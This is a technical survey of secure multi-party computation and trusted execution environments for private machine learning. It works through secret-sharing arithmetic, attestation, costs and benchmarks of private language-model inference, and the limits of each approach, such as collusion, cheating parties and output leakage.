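# Combining secure multi-party computation with trusted execution environments for private machine learning

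## Two ways to compute on private data

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) is a family of cryptographic protocols that let several parties compute a joint result without seeing each other's inputs. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. Both protect data during computation. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or a network, but a normal program must decrypt the data to work on it, and whoever controls the machine can then read it.

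LMU University Hospital in Munich and the Policlinico Gemelli in Rome had each treated 24 patients with radiotherapy for metastases of the adrenal gland. The treatment is uncommon, so neither hospital had many cases to learn from alone. They wanted joint statistics, but strict privacy law made it difficult to merge their records. *Privacy-friendly evaluation of patient data with secure multiparty computation* (Ballhausen, Corradini et al., 2024) describes how they instead ran an MPC protocol on three servers, one for each hospital and a third for the university, LMU Munich. Neither hospital saw the other's records, and the researcher who entered the queries saw counts, medians and quantiles but no individual patient's record.

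That study did not train a model, but the roles carry over to machine learning. *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, 2018) distinguishes two settings. In joint training, several data owners obtain one model from their combined data without showing the data to each other. In private prediction, a client gets a prediction from a company's trained model without the company seeing the request or the client seeing the model.

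### Splitting a number into shares

Suppose Munich wants to add the number of men among its patients, 16, to a joint total without revealing that number to any server. All arithmetic is modulo 100, so only the last two digits count. Munich picks a random number from 0 to 99, say 71, and sends it to server A. It sends server B 45, the number that brings the sum back to 16, since 71 + 45 = 116. Each server now holds a secret share. Server B can't learn anything about Munich's count from the 45, because for every possible count from 0 to 99 there is exactly one value of the other share that fits, and all of those values are equally likely.

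Rome does the same with its 13 men and sends 38 to server A and 75 to server B. Server A adds its two shares and gets 109, so it keeps 9. Server B adds 45 and 75 and keeps 20. Neither result means anything alone, but 9 + 20 = 29, the number of men in the pooled group. (The real study spread its shares over three servers, using a commercial system called Sharemind.)

This is additive secret sharing, which needs every share to rebuild the secret. Evans and colleagues define the general case by a threshold *t*, where any *t* of the *n* shares rebuild the secret and any *t* − 1 reveal nothing. Shamir's scheme, the best-known one with a lower threshold, hides the secret as the value of a random polynomial at zero and gives each party one point on the curve. If one server is lost, the others can still rebuild the secret, but a smaller group of servers can also collude to read it.

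Adding secrets or multiplying them by a public number takes no messages between the servers, but multiplying two secrets does. If *x* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *y* = *y*₁ + *y*₂, the product is *x*₁*y*₁ + *x*₁*y*₂ + *x*₂*y*₁ + *x*₂*y*₂, and each of the two middle terms needs one number from server A and one from server B, which the servers cannot just swap. Protocols solve this with correlated randomness, which consists of related random values (usually Beaver triples or random oblivious transfers) that the parties use up during the computation. These values do not depend on anyone's input, so the parties can prepare them in advance, in what cryptographers call the offline phase. The computation on the actual inputs is the online phase.

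The difference between adding and multiplying matters a great deal for neural networks, which mostly alternate between linear and non-linear steps. Linear steps, such as matrix multiplications and convolutions, multiply the inputs by the model's weights and add up the products. Non-linear steps apply functions that no weighted sum can express. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, max-pooling keeps the largest number in a group, and softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities.

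Linear steps suit secret sharing. If the weights are public, each server can do the whole step on its own shares. If the weights are secret, the servers have to exchange messages, but they are still only adding and multiplying. ReLU is harder because it depends on whether a number is negative, and a server can't tell that from its own share. For example, if the numbers 50 to 99 stand for −50 to −1, then 97 means −3, and it can be split into the shares 60 and 37. If each server applied ReLU to its own share, the first would treat 60 as negative and turn it into 0, and the second would keep 37. The total would be 37, but the right answer is 0. So the servers need a separate protocol for comparing numbers that neither of them can see.

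### Who might cheat

The protection described so far fails if servers A and B combine their shares. The assumption that they won't is called non-collusion, and mathematics can't verify it because it concerns the behavior of people and institutions. In the Munich and Rome study, it rested on a cooperation agreement and on who ran the servers. LMU Munich was the neutral third party, although one of the two hospitals belongs to it. That seems good enough for a pilot study between friendly partners, but competing companies would probably want a more independent third party.

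Cryptographers also distinguish parties by how badly they might behave. A semi-honest party follows the protocol exactly, but keeps everything it receives and tries to learn from it. A malicious party may do anything, including sending false shares or stopping halfway. Evans and colleagues defend semi-honest security, despite its apparent weakness, partly because it fits a real situation in which everyone trusts the participants to behave today, but somebody might steal their stored data later.

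Protocols also differ in how many corrupt parties they tolerate, whether those parties are semi-honest or malicious. Some are secure only with an honest majority, meaning that fewer than half of the parties are corrupt. Others remain secure when all parties but one are corrupt. Two-party protocols need this second guarantee, because an honest majority of two would mean that neither party is corrupt.

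The standard definition of security combines these notions by comparing a protocol with an imaginary setting in which everyone hands their inputs to a perfectly reliable third party, which computes the result and returns nothing else. The protocol is secure if an attacker can achieve no more against it than the same attacker could in that setting.

### Building the third party out of hardware

A TEE tries to provide such a third party in hardware. *SoK*, a survey by Liu, Huang and colleagues of designs that combine MPC with TEEs, treats a TEE as this third party when all participants accept that it keeps secrets. The protected program is called an enclave, a term that *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of how developers build TEE software, uses for both single processes and whole virtual machines. The hardware isolates the enclave and encrypts its memory. Inside the chip the data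 is unencrypted, so the program runs as any program would, with no special treatment for ReLU. The industry calls this practice confidential computing, which the Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023) defines as protecting data in use by computing in a hardware-based, attested TEE.

Intel SGX, among the first commercial TEEs, protects part of a single process. The developer divides an application into a trusted part, which runs in the enclave, and an untrusted part, which runs outside it, as does the operating system. *Arca* (2026) notes that the trusted code is small enough to audit, but the program has to leave the enclave and return whenever it needs the operating system, for instance to read a file.

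Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, usually called a confidential virtual machine. The guest operating system and all its applications are inside the protected boundary, while the hypervisor, the software a cloud company uses to run many virtual machines on one computer, is outside. *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025) names the ability to run existing applications unmodified as the main benefit. The drawback is that users must trust an entire operating system. Manufacturers seem to find this tradeoff worthwhile, since *ODYSSEY* (2026) reports that more and more of them, including Intel, are turning to the virtual-machine design. Machine learning software, with its large libraries and drivers, would also be awkward to cut down to fit in a small SGX enclave.

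Suppose the two hospitals had used a confidential virtual machine in some company's data centre. Rome cannot look inside that computer, so it relies on attestation, a signed statement from the hardware of which code an enclave is running. It works roughly like this:

1. When the enclave starts, the hardware computes a measurement, which is a short fingerprint of the code it has loaded.
2. The hardware signs the measurement with a key whose certificate leads back to the manufacturer.
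3. Rome checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one it expects for the agreed program.
4. If they match, Rome sets up an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave and sends its records. Clients do the same in *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025), using a standard key exchange.

Munich goes through the same steps, and the enclave then decrypts both tables, computes the statistics and releases only those. The details vary between manufacturers. For example, SGX and SEV-SNP report a single measurement, while TDX has five measurement registers, four of which can change while the enclave runs.

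Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) stress in *AMD SEV-SNP* that attestation proves which code the machine loaded, but not whether that code is correct. A program with a back door still gets a valid measurement, so somebody has to read the program and know which measurement belongs to it.

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which lie outside the boundary of a CPU's TEE. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends the boundary to them. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains that this mode always needs a confidential virtual machine on the CPU side. Hopper, the first GPU generation to offer the mode, encrypts the traffic between CPU and GPU. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Hopper's H100 does not encrypt the GPU's own memory or protect the direct links between GPUs, but the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both.

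On Blackwell, the customer can check the CPU and the GPU together. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes one attestation report for the virtual machine and another for the GPU, which releases its session keys only after the whole chain has passed the check. The check is still incomplete when several GPUs work together, because the host runs the software that controls the switches between them and attestation does not yet cover that software (*The Serialized Bridge*, 2026).

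### What neither approach protects

Munich knows that 16 of the 29 men are its own patients, so once the total is revealed, it can subtract to find that Rome has 13. Neither the secret sharing nor an enclave could have prevented this, because the total was what the hospitals wanted to know. Lindell (2020), in *Secure Multiparty Computation (MPC)*, gives the example of two people who compute the average of their salaries, after which each can work out what the other earns.

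The ages in the study are a less obvious example. The researcher asked for the quantiles of age over all 48 patients, and the lowest and highest values were 38 and 91, the exact ages of the youngest and oldest patients. The same query on the Munich patients alone returned the same two values, so Munich treated a patient of each age. This probably harms nobody, but it shows how a harmless-looking summary can contain facts about individual people. *Privacy-preserving data sharing infrastructures for medical research* concludes that cryptographic methods do not inherently make outputs safe. Safe outputs come from restricting which analyses people may run or from deliberately perturbing the results.

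A trained model is also an output, and a very large one. *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing* (Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi, 2022) lists what an adversary may be able to learn from a model or its training updates. From mildest to worst, these are whether a certain record was in the training data, a private attribute of the people in it, and the records themselves. The model's owner is also at risk, because a customer with enough predictions can sometimes use them to train a copy. *Private Machine Learning via Multi-Party Computation*, Schneider's keynote of June 2026, concludes that there is no need to design private protocols for very simple models, such as support vector machines, because they are so easy to steal. That sounds right, since if customers can rebuild the model anyway, the company might as well let them run it on their own machines, which also hides their requests.

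Generative models output free text, so it is much harder to say in advance what the output may reveal. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) proposes running these models inside TEEs and treats controlling leakage through the output as a separate task from what the TEE does.

Both approaches also accept false inputs. The imaginary third party accepts whatever people give it, so a secure protocol does too. If two people compare salaries, nothing stops one of them from entering the largest possible number. Attestation doesn't help, because it covers the code and not whether the data is true. In joint training, a participant can add mislabelled records and push the model towards wrong decisions, as Mo and colleagues describe. Secrecy arguably makes this worse, because nobody is allowed to check the other parties' records for anything odd. Lindell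 mentions a partial remedy, requiring signed inputs and checking the signatures inside the computation. This shows where a record came from, but an honest signer can still sign a wrong record.

Neither approach guarantees in general that a result will arrive, either. In a two-party protocol, a malicious party can obtain its own result and then withhold the last message, though protocols can prevent this when a majority of the parties are honest. The host of an enclave can shut it down before it returns a result.

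### Dividing the work

Secret sharing never puts the pooled table of 48 patients into readable form, but the hospitals have to trust that the servers will not combine their shares. An enclave holds the readable table inside one chip, so the hospitals have to trust that chip, its maker and whoever has physical custody of it. Hybrid designs mix the two kinds of trust, and Liu and colleagues sort the published ones by how much secrecy they require from the TEE. Some require complete secrecy. Others assume that an observer can see the pattern of the enclave's memory accesses. A third group assumes that the TEE keeps no secrets and uses it only for work that involves no sensitive data, or for checking other parties' messages. The rest make different assumptions for different data.

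The hospitals could have chosen any of these designs. If the enclave did all the work, an attacker who could read everything inside it would have all 48 records. If the enclave only checked messages, the same attacker would find no records there, but the cryptography would have to do nearly all of the computing. Designs in between differ in how they divide the work between the cryptography and the hardware, and in what is lost if someone breaks into the hardware.

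## What secure multi-party computation costs and when its guarantee fails

An MPC protocol spends its time computing on shares, sending bytes and waiting for replies. Ma, Li and Schmid (2026), in *FuseFSS*, a system that runs language models on secret shares, estimate the total as

time = local computation + 2 × bytes ÷ bandwidth + rounds × delay

Bytes is the amount of data each party sends, and the 2 accounts for the equal amount it receives. Delay is the round-trip time between the parties. In each round, the parties exchange messages and wait for replies before continuing, so more bandwidth doesn't reduce the last term.

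Ma and colleagues' measurements on BERT-base, a language model of roughly 110 million parameters used mostly to classify text, show how much the network affects running time. For an input of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), the servers' GPUs computed for 1.0 seconds and each server sent 0.89 gigabytes. On a link with 400 megabytes a second and a delay of 4 milliseconds, they project a total of 9.9 seconds. By their formula, sending the data takes about 4.5 of those seconds, and the delay over some 1,100 rounds of communication takes roughly another 4.5. Between distant data centres, at 40 megabytes a second and 70 milliseconds, the same protocol would need about two minutes, including one second of GPU computation.

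A published MPC timing therefore means little unless the network it was measured on is also reported. Ma and colleagues measured 1.15 seconds for BERT-base, of which communication took 0.13 seconds. Two independent organisations are unlikely to have a link as fast as the one used in that measurement.

### Multiplying two shared numbers

Servers can add shared numbers without exchanging anything, as the hospitals' counts of male patients showed. To multiply, they use up a Beaver triple, named after the cryptographer Donald Beaver. It consists of random numbers *a* and *b* and their product *c*, and each server holds only a share of each. Suppose two servers want to multiply *x* = 7 by *y* = 5, again modulo 100:

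| Value | Server A's share | Server B's share | Sum modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 60 | 47 | 7 |
| *y* | 81 | 24 | 5 |
| *a* | 50 | 62 | 12 |
| *b* | 17 | 13 | 30 |
| *c* | 90 | 70 | 60 |

1. Each server subtracts its share of *a* from its share of *x*, and its share of *b* from its share of *y*. Server A gets 10 and 64, and server B gets 85 and 11.
2. The servers send each other these results and add them up. Both now know *e* = *x* − *a* = 95 and *f* = *y* − *b* = 75.
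3. Each server multiplies *e* by its share of *b* and *f* by its share of *a*, and adds its share of *c*. Server A also adds *e* × *f*. Server A gets 90 + 1,615 + 3,750 + 7,125 = 12,580 and keeps 80. Server B gets 70 + 1,235 + 4,650 = 5,955 and keeps 55.

The new shares add up to 135, so the product is 35. This works because *x* = *a* + *e* and *y* = *b* + *f*, so *xy* = *ab* + *eb* + *fa* + *ef*. Once *e* and *f* are public, each server only has to multiply its shares by public numbers, which it can do alone.

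Neither server learns anything about *x* from seeing 95, just as neither learns anything about a secret from a single share. But this protection works only once per triple. If the servers masked another secret, 9, with the same *a*, they would open 97 and could subtract 95 to learn that the second secret is 2 larger than the first. Ma and colleagues therefore generate a fresh mask for every value in the network, so every prediction uses up new random material.

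Multiplying two matrices takes much less communication than doing each multiplication separately, because the parties can add up their partial products before sending anything. *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning with Lightweight Trusted Hardware* (Huang, Hoang and colleagues, 2024) describes this for three parties. Multiplying two 100 by 100 matrices takes a million multiplications, but each party sends only about 10,000 numbers, one for each entry of the result, all in the same round.

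### Finding out whether a hidden number is negative

Computing ReLU requires the sign of a number that no server can see. In the earlier example, the number is −3 and the shares are 60 and 37. Each server first checks whether its share is at least 50, which is true for server A and false for server B. Each then takes the remainder after dividing its share by 50, which gives 10 and 37. The hidden number is negative if an odd number of these statements are true: A's share is at least 50, B's share is at least 50, and the two remainders add up to at least 50. Here only the first is true, so the number is negative.

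The servers need to cooperate only on the statement about the remainders, which is true exactly when B's 37 is at least A's 50 − 10 = 40. To check it, they have to compare a number that only A knows with a number that only B knows. *Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses the same reduction in its protocols for language models and cites an earlier system, CrypTFlow2, as the source.

The usual tool for the comparison is oblivious transfer. A sender offers several messages, and a receiver picks one and learns only that message. The sender doesn't learn which one the receiver picked. In a random oblivious transfer, the messages and the choice are random, so the parties can prepare it before they have inputs and adapt it to them later.

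In principle, A could prepare one message for every number B might hold, each with the right answer for that number, and B could pick the one that applies. For 32-bit numbers that would mean more than four billion messages. Li, Totonchi Asl and colleagues (2026), in *TAMI-MPC*, describe the shortcut that most current systems take:

1. The parties cut each 32-bit number into eight blocks of four bits. A block has only 16 possible values, so for each one A prepares 16 messages.
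2. A hides every answer with the same random bit, which it keeps. B picks the message for its own block. A's random bit and B's message are now two shares of the answer, and neither party knows the answer itself.
3. The parties merge neighbouring blocks. As with decimal digits, the higher block decides unless the two higher blocks are equal, in which case the lower one does. After three levels of merging, eight answers have become one.

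Each of the eight blocks uses four random oblivious transfers, for a total of 32. Merging the blocks into one takes seven merges. Each merge needs two secure multiplications of single bits, and each multiplication uses one Beaver triple for bits, which takes two random oblivious transfers to produce. The merges therefore use 7 × 4 = 28 transfers, bringing the total to 60 for comparing one pair of numbers. The comparison takes five rounds, two for the blocks and one for each of the three levels of merging. ReLU then needs one more multiplication, of the hidden number by the hidden result of the comparison.

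*Interflow* (Totonchi Asl, Nouri et al., 2026) explains why a bit triple needs two oblivious transfers. Each party picks random bits as its shares of *a* and *b*, so the product *ab* contains two terms that each multiply a bit from one party by a bit from the other. For the first term, party 0 offers two bits, a random bit *r* and *r* XOR its share of *a*, and party 1's share of *b* determines which one it receives. The received bit and *r* are then the two parties' shares of that term. The parties swap roles for the second term.

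Sixty transfers take little work, but a neural network makes millions of comparisons. Totonchi Asl and colleagues attribute about 97% of the work in ReLU and max-pooling to these comparisons. They ran ResNet-50, an image classifier with 50 layers, under Cheetah, a two-party protocol, and the client used about 515 million oblivious transfers for one prediction. The prediction took 380 seconds on a server processor. The random material for the transfers did not fit in memory, so the program stopped 56 times to make more. On a small device with less memory, it stopped 2,269 times, and making more random material took 43% of the time the client spent on comparisons.

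All comparisons in one layer can share the same rounds. A wider layer therefore mostly costs bytes, and a deeper network costs rounds.

Function secret sharing, which Ma and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues both use, avoids most of these rounds. Each server receives a key during the offline phase. Online, the servers reveal the sum of the hidden number and a random mask, and each evaluates its own key on that sum to get a share of the answer without further messages. The keys are large and work only once. For the BERT-base prediction that took 0.89 gigabytes of online traffic per server, they came to 13.7 gigabytes. In Ma and colleagues' system, the keys come from a dealer, an additional party that distributes correlated randomness and then takes no further part.

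### What this does to a neural network

Linear steps take up most of the time when a neural network runs on an ordinary computer. Huang and colleagues measured the linear share at 85% for AlexNet, an early image classifier. Under MPC, that share fell to about 5%. The team processed 128 images with Falcon+, their improved version of an existing protocol for three semi-honest parties, over a slow link of 40 megabytes a second with a 70-millisecond delay. The linear layers took 2.0 seconds and the non-linear layers took 36.6.

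They designed a competing system, so they had some reason to make Falcon+ look slow. But they also gave it GPU support and a protocol for softmax, which the original lacked, and this suggests a fair comparison. The results for two larger tests, again with batches of 128 on the slow link, were:

| Network | Computation | Communication | Total | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (images) | 523 s | 916 s | 1,439 s | 22.9 GB |
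| Small Transformer (text) | 4 s | 317 s | 321 s | 0.07 GB |

Sending data takes up well over half of ResNet18's communication time, since its 22.9 gigabytes need nearly ten minutes at 40 megabytes a second. The Transformer's 72 megabytes take only about two seconds, so nearly all of its 317 seconds must be network delay. At 70 milliseconds per round, that means around 4,500 rounds. Softmax is the likely cause, because the protocol has to find a maximum, compute exponentials and divide, and each step has to wait for the one before.

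On a fast local network with a delay of 0.2 milliseconds, the Transformer finished in 4 seconds, while ResNet18 still took 546 seconds. Moving the servers closer together would nearly solve the problem for the Transformer, but servers in the same building are more likely to share an owner or administrator, which makes it harder to trust that they won't collude.

### Language models

*From Models to Services* (2026), a review of ways to assure customers about AI services, credits PUMA with the first MPC evaluation of a model with 7 billion parameters. PUMA used three semi-honest servers and took about five minutes per token on LLaMA-7B. That figure is now outdated, but progress since then is harder to measure than the speedups in paper titles suggest.

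Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, reviewed 62 systems from 2022 to July 2026. They checked whether each pair of results rested on the same assumptions about privacy, attackers, models, costs and networks. Only one of the 1,891 pairs did, and only because one paper had reimplemented the other's system. They also found that the largest model run under conventional cryptographic protection grew from 0.34 billion parameters in 2022 to 13 billion in 2024, then stopped growing.

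They collected the reported cost of generating one token for models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, and projected it to 70 billion:

| System | Set-up | 7–13 billion | 70 billion (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | Two servers and a dealer, GPUs, online phase only | 23–38 s | about 115 s |
| PUMA | Three servers, 20 gigabits a second | 164 s | about 27 min |
| BumbleBee | Client and server, no GPU | 832 s | about 2.3 h |
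| NEXUS | Homomorphic encryption only, four A100 GPUs, 32 requests at once | 52 s | about 7.6 min |

PUMA's 164 seconds is the time to generate one more token after the prompt, so it doesn't contradict the five-minute figure. An ordinary GPU server running a 70-billion-parameter model takes tens of milliseconds per token. According to Cheng and colleagues' own comparison, none of these four systems protects against a malicious party.

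SIGMA's lead depends partly on the table leaving out the keys it needs for function secret sharing, which came to 255–419 gigabytes per query. Das and colleagues project 1.4 terabytes of keys at 70 billion parameters. Sending them over a local network at 9.4 gigabits a second would take about 20 minutes, ten times as long as the online phase. A dealer could send the keys overnight, so this doesn't rule such systems out, but someone has to store the keys, and every token uses up another set.

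NEXUS relies on homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on data without decrypting it. The client sends its encrypted input and then waits, so there are almost no rounds of communication, but the server has far more computing to do. The 52-second figure also depends on processing 32 requests together, and a single request took about 28 minutes. THOR, a more recent system, also uses homomorphic encryption and is not MPC proper.

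Many two-party protocols, including BumbleBee, use homomorphic encryption for linear steps and secret shares for the rest. *FESC* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to long documents. A Transformer's attention step compares every token with every other, so doubling a document's length quadruples the computation for that step. *FESC* therefore replaces the Transformer with Mamba-2, a type of model whose computation grows in proportion to length. With both parties semi-honest, a 12-layer model processed 2,048 tokens, perhaps three or four pages, in 77 minutes on one A100 GPU or 36 minutes on four.

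Ma and colleagues have since run conventional language models somewhat faster than SIGMA. Two semi-honest servers, each with one RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPU, processed 64 tokens through LLaMA-7B in 8.9 seconds with 134 gigabytes of keys, and through LLaMA-3.1-8B in 10.6 seconds with 160 gigabytes. On the same machines, SIGMA took 10.9 seconds for LLaMA-7B, well under its published times, so newer GPUs and perhaps shorter inputs seem to explain more of the improvement since 2024 than the new protocol does.

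Protection against malicious parties is still limited to much smaller models. Cheng and colleagues' Mosformer runs on three servers and tolerates one that deviates from the protocol. With GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, and an input of 64 tokens, the online phase took 17 seconds on a fast network and 175 on a slow one. The offline phase took another 55 and 678 seconds. PUMA, which assumes semi-honest servers and has no separate offline phase, took 38 and 358 seconds for the same job. Cheng and colleagues call modern large language models impractical under cryptography for now.

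Small models designed for secure computation can be fast. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) describes the system that won one track of iDASH 2026, a privacy and security competition. The system predicts whether a secret drug molecule will bind to a known protein, and two servers with GPUs take under 10 milliseconds per prediction. Its designers moved as much of the model as possible onto the public protein and minimized non-linear operations on the drug. Most of the remaining time goes to network communication. For anyone who can choose or retrain the model, its design probably matters more than the choice of protocol.

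### Why open weights make the problem easier

Das and colleagues reviewed 62 systems, 49 of which hide both the client's input and the company's model. Only the input has to stay secret if anyone can download the model's weights.

Public weights help first with linear steps, which the servers can then compute without exchanging messages. The drug system relies on this, and Ma and colleagues' experiments also assume public weights.

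A public model also lets the client do the non-linear steps itself. The intermediate values come from the client's own input, so the client may see them and compute an ordinary ReLU on its own device. If the model were secret, this would leak its weights. A client that sees the output of a linear layer could send an input with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and read off a whole column of weights.

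*Maverick* (2026) describes a system of this kind for a weak client, such as a phone, and one powerful untrusted server. The client masks its data, the server does the linear operations on the masked data, and the client can check the answers. The paper reports tests on open models with up to 400 billion parameters, with negligible extra work for the server. The system avoids secure comparison altogether, so it can run much larger models than any in the table above, but the client has to take part in every layer.

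*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) uses two servers that may be malicious but must not collude. The model's owner publishes extra information with the weights, which the client uses to check the result. The paper reports a speedup of 11 to 14 times over SIGMA, with no more work for the servers than running the model normally. A client can use Llama 2-70B, which takes up 140 gigabytes, with 179 megabytes of local storage.

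Both appeared after Das and colleagues had closed their collection, and they handle models well above its limit of 13 billion parameters. They don't help a company that wants to keep its own model secret. But open models have improved a lot, and a hospital that only wants to keep its patients' records from a cloud provider doesn't need to hide the weights.

### Database queries

The two hospitals wanted counts and quantiles, which don't require a neural network. Joins, which match records from two tables, such as patients with their prescriptions, take the most computation in data analysis. An MPC program must do the same work whatever the data are, or the amount of work would reveal something about them. A filter therefore returns a table as long as its input, with the rejected rows hidden. A join must allow for every row in one table matching every row in the other. If each table has a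 million rows, the output has a trillion, and a further join multiplies the number again.

*ORQ* (Baum and Buxbaum, 2025) avoids this for many queries. People who share private data usually want a total or an average, and ORQ computes these while it joins the tables, so no intermediate table grows much beyond the input. For example, if a key appears three times in one table and four times in the other, multiplying the two counts gives the number of matching rows, 12, without listing them. The work grows only slightly faster than the number of rows, as in sorting, and doubling the data adds only a fixed number of rounds.

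Baum and Buxbaum's system, ORQ, was the first to run all 22 business queries in the standard TPC-H benchmark under MPC, except for operations on parts of text strings. It ran them at Scale Factor 10, about 10 gigabytes of raw data. Earlier systems reached that size only by leaking some information or relying on trusted computing resources. ORQ also sorted up to half a billion rows, ten times more than the best published result.

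For some queries, such as a circular one in which table A must match B, B must match C, and C must match A, ORQ still falls back on comparing every row with every other. But none of the 31 queries that Baum and Buxbaum collected from the benchmark and earlier MPC research had this problem. Data analysis under MPC therefore looks much closer to practical use than running large language models under MPC, at least for organisations that can wait for an answer.

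### When parties collude

The guarantee depends first on the parties not pooling what they know. ORQ supports protocols for two, three and four servers, and each tolerates only one corrupt server. The extra servers can add speed or protection against cheating, but they don't protect against collusion between two or more servers. In the three-server scheme that Huang and colleagues use, each server holds two of the three shares of every number, so any two servers can together reconstruct all the data. They can do this after the computation by combining stored files, and the protocol gives the other parties no way to detect it.

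A dealer adds one more party who might collude. In the multiplication above, both servers saw *e* = 95. The dealer who produced the triple would know that *a* = 12, and by sharing it with either server would let that server compute *x* = 95 + 12 = 107, or 7. The dealer never sees the inputs and may be offline by the time they arrive, but colluding with one server is enough to reveal them. SIGMA, Ma and colleagues' system and the winner of the iDASH track all have this weakness, and the winner's designers list removing the dealer as future work. Mosformer has no dealer. Its three servers generate the keys among themselves, which is part of why its offline phase is so slow.

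### When a party cheats or quits

Most published systems assume that everyone follows the protocol, which is called the semi-honest model. Of the 62 systems Das and colleagues reviewed, 55 use this model, four withstand malicious parties, and three have papers that are unclear on this point.

Suppose server B in the multiplication sends 12 instead of 11 in step 2. Both servers then compute *f* = 76. Server A ends up with 25 and server B with 17, so the product comes out as 42, which is 7 × 6. Server B has added 1 to *y* without knowing *x* or *y*. Server A can't detect this, because every value it receives still looks random. The error equals *x*, so anyone who later learned both the wrong and right results could subtract them and recover the secret 7.

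Protocols against malicious parties detect cheating by repeating work on several servers and checking that the results agree. This can add a lot of time and traffic. On the fast network, the checks increased the online phase of Mosformer for GPT-2 from 5.7 to 17.4 seconds and its traffic from 0.45 to 3.07 gigabytes. In Huang and colleagues' tests of Falcon+ on the slow link, the checks increased the running time of ResNet18 from 24 to 83 minutes.

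ORQ's malicious protocol and the one that Huang and colleagues propose both provide security with abort, which means that honest parties stop when they detect something wrong. The data stay secret, but one party can block the computation as often as it likes. Baum and Buxbaum say that ORQ could be changed to finish anyway. That is impossible with two-party additive sharing, because if one server disappears, the other's shares are just random numbers. A crash then has the same effect as sabotage, so the hospitals would need to think about reliability too.

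### When the numbers come out wrong

Secret sharing works on whole numbers, so protocols store fractions in fixed-point form, as multiples of some small unit. If the unit is a tenth, 1.5 is stored as 15. Multiplying 15 by 15 gives 225, which is in hundredths, so the protocol drops the last digit to get back to tenths. The result is 2.2 instead of 2.25. But if all arithmetic is modulo 100, 225 wraps around to 25 and the result is 0.2. The servers would not notice this error, because none of them can see the numbers.

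Real protocols use far more digits. Huang and colleagues use 32 bits, 13 of them for the fraction, which covers numbers from about −262,000 to 262,000. Accuracy on ResNet18 fell from 84.76% to 84.37%, and in most of their tests about one more input in a batch of 128 got a wrong label. They warn that the loss could be larger if some weights or intermediate values fall outside the range. Ma and colleagues found that their fixed-point arithmetic changed accuracy by between −0.25 and +0.59 percentage points compared with ordinary inference, across 13 combinations of model and task.

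Shorter numbers make a protocol faster but less exact. When Cheng and colleagues let Mosformer switch to shorter numbers for some steps, an ordinary Transformer ran 30% faster on the local network, but the drop in BERT's accuracy on one text-classification task grew from 0.4% to 1.7%. Replacing functions such as softmax with simpler ones can reduce accuracy more. Cheng and colleagues report a loss of over 5% for MPCFormer, an earlier system that did this. Retraining can recover much of the lost accuracy, but it requires readable training data, which is awkward if MPC was used because nobody may see the data.

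### Assumptions behind the encryption, and what stays visible

A single additive share reveals nothing about the secret value, no matter how much computing power its holder has. Protocols that use homomorphic encryption give a weaker guarantee, because their secrecy also depends on certain mathematical problems remaining hard to solve. Zhu and colleagues' security proof for FESC assumes that CKKS, the encryption scheme they use, is secure. If someone broke CKKS, a server that had kept the encrypted inputs could read them years later.

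Even an unbroken protocol leaks some information. Das and colleagues list the length of the input, the number of tokens and the volume of traffic, and note that papers treat such leaks inconsistently. For a chatbot, the lengths of a question and its answer may reveal something about the topic.

Ma and colleagues found a subtler leak in function secret sharing. The number of comparisons in a key could depend on the random mask. A server already sees the sum of the mask and the secret, so anything it learned about the mask would also tell it something about the secret. Ma and colleagues fixed this by padding every key to the same shape. In a test of one activation function, the padding raised evaluation time from 0.26 to 1.01 milliseconds.

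## What running inside a TEE costs, compared with MPC

A program inside an enclave computes on unencrypted data and exchanges no messages with other parties, but it still runs slower than it would outside because the hardware encrypts data leaving the chip and checks data coming back. Published throughput losses for language models on confidential GPUs range from under 1% to 88%. The loss depends mainly on how much data the software moves across the protected boundary, and how often.

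### Where the extra time goes

Memory encryption slows every program in a TEE that needs more memory than the processor's caches can hold. *Confidential LLM Inference*, a paper from ETH Zurich, measured this slowdown for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on a single Intel processor, without a GPU. The model ran 4.8 to 6.2% slower in SGX than on the bare machine, and 5.5 to 10.7% slower in a TDX virtual machine. Part of TDX's slowdown comes from virtualization, since an ordinary virtual machine with no protection was already 1.8 to 5.4% slower. Large batches cut TDX's slowdown to about 2% at best, because the processor then does more arithmetic for each number it fetches from memory.

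Performance was much worse when the work was spread over both processors of a server. TDX lost 12 to 24%, and SGX's overhead reached 230%. The hardware encrypts traffic between the processors, and neither TEE reliably keeps data in the memory next to the processor that uses it. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 doesn't fit in one processor's memory, so it has to be spread over both.

SGX programs also slow down whenever they leave the enclave, because the processor has to save the enclave's state and clear its caches before the operating system can take over. Matrix multiplication rarely leaves the enclave, but a program that handles many small files or messages does so constantly. The Zurich team used Gramine, a small library that handles some operating system requests inside the enclave. A confidential virtual machine contains its own operating system and so avoids most of these exits, but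 data moving to or from disks, networks and GPUs still has to cross the virtual machine's boundary.

Running in an enclave tends to slow simple data analysis by a larger factor than a neural network, because simple analysis does little computing between decrypting its input and encrypting its output. *Sharing without Showing* (2024) compares an enclave with an unprotected service on four small tasks, including a sum and a histogram. On average, the enclave took 1.62 times as long. For the sum, uploading the data took 1.43 times as long and adding it up took 1.84 times as long. These overheads are small next to those of MPC for most tasks, but addition is the operation MPC handles most efficiently.

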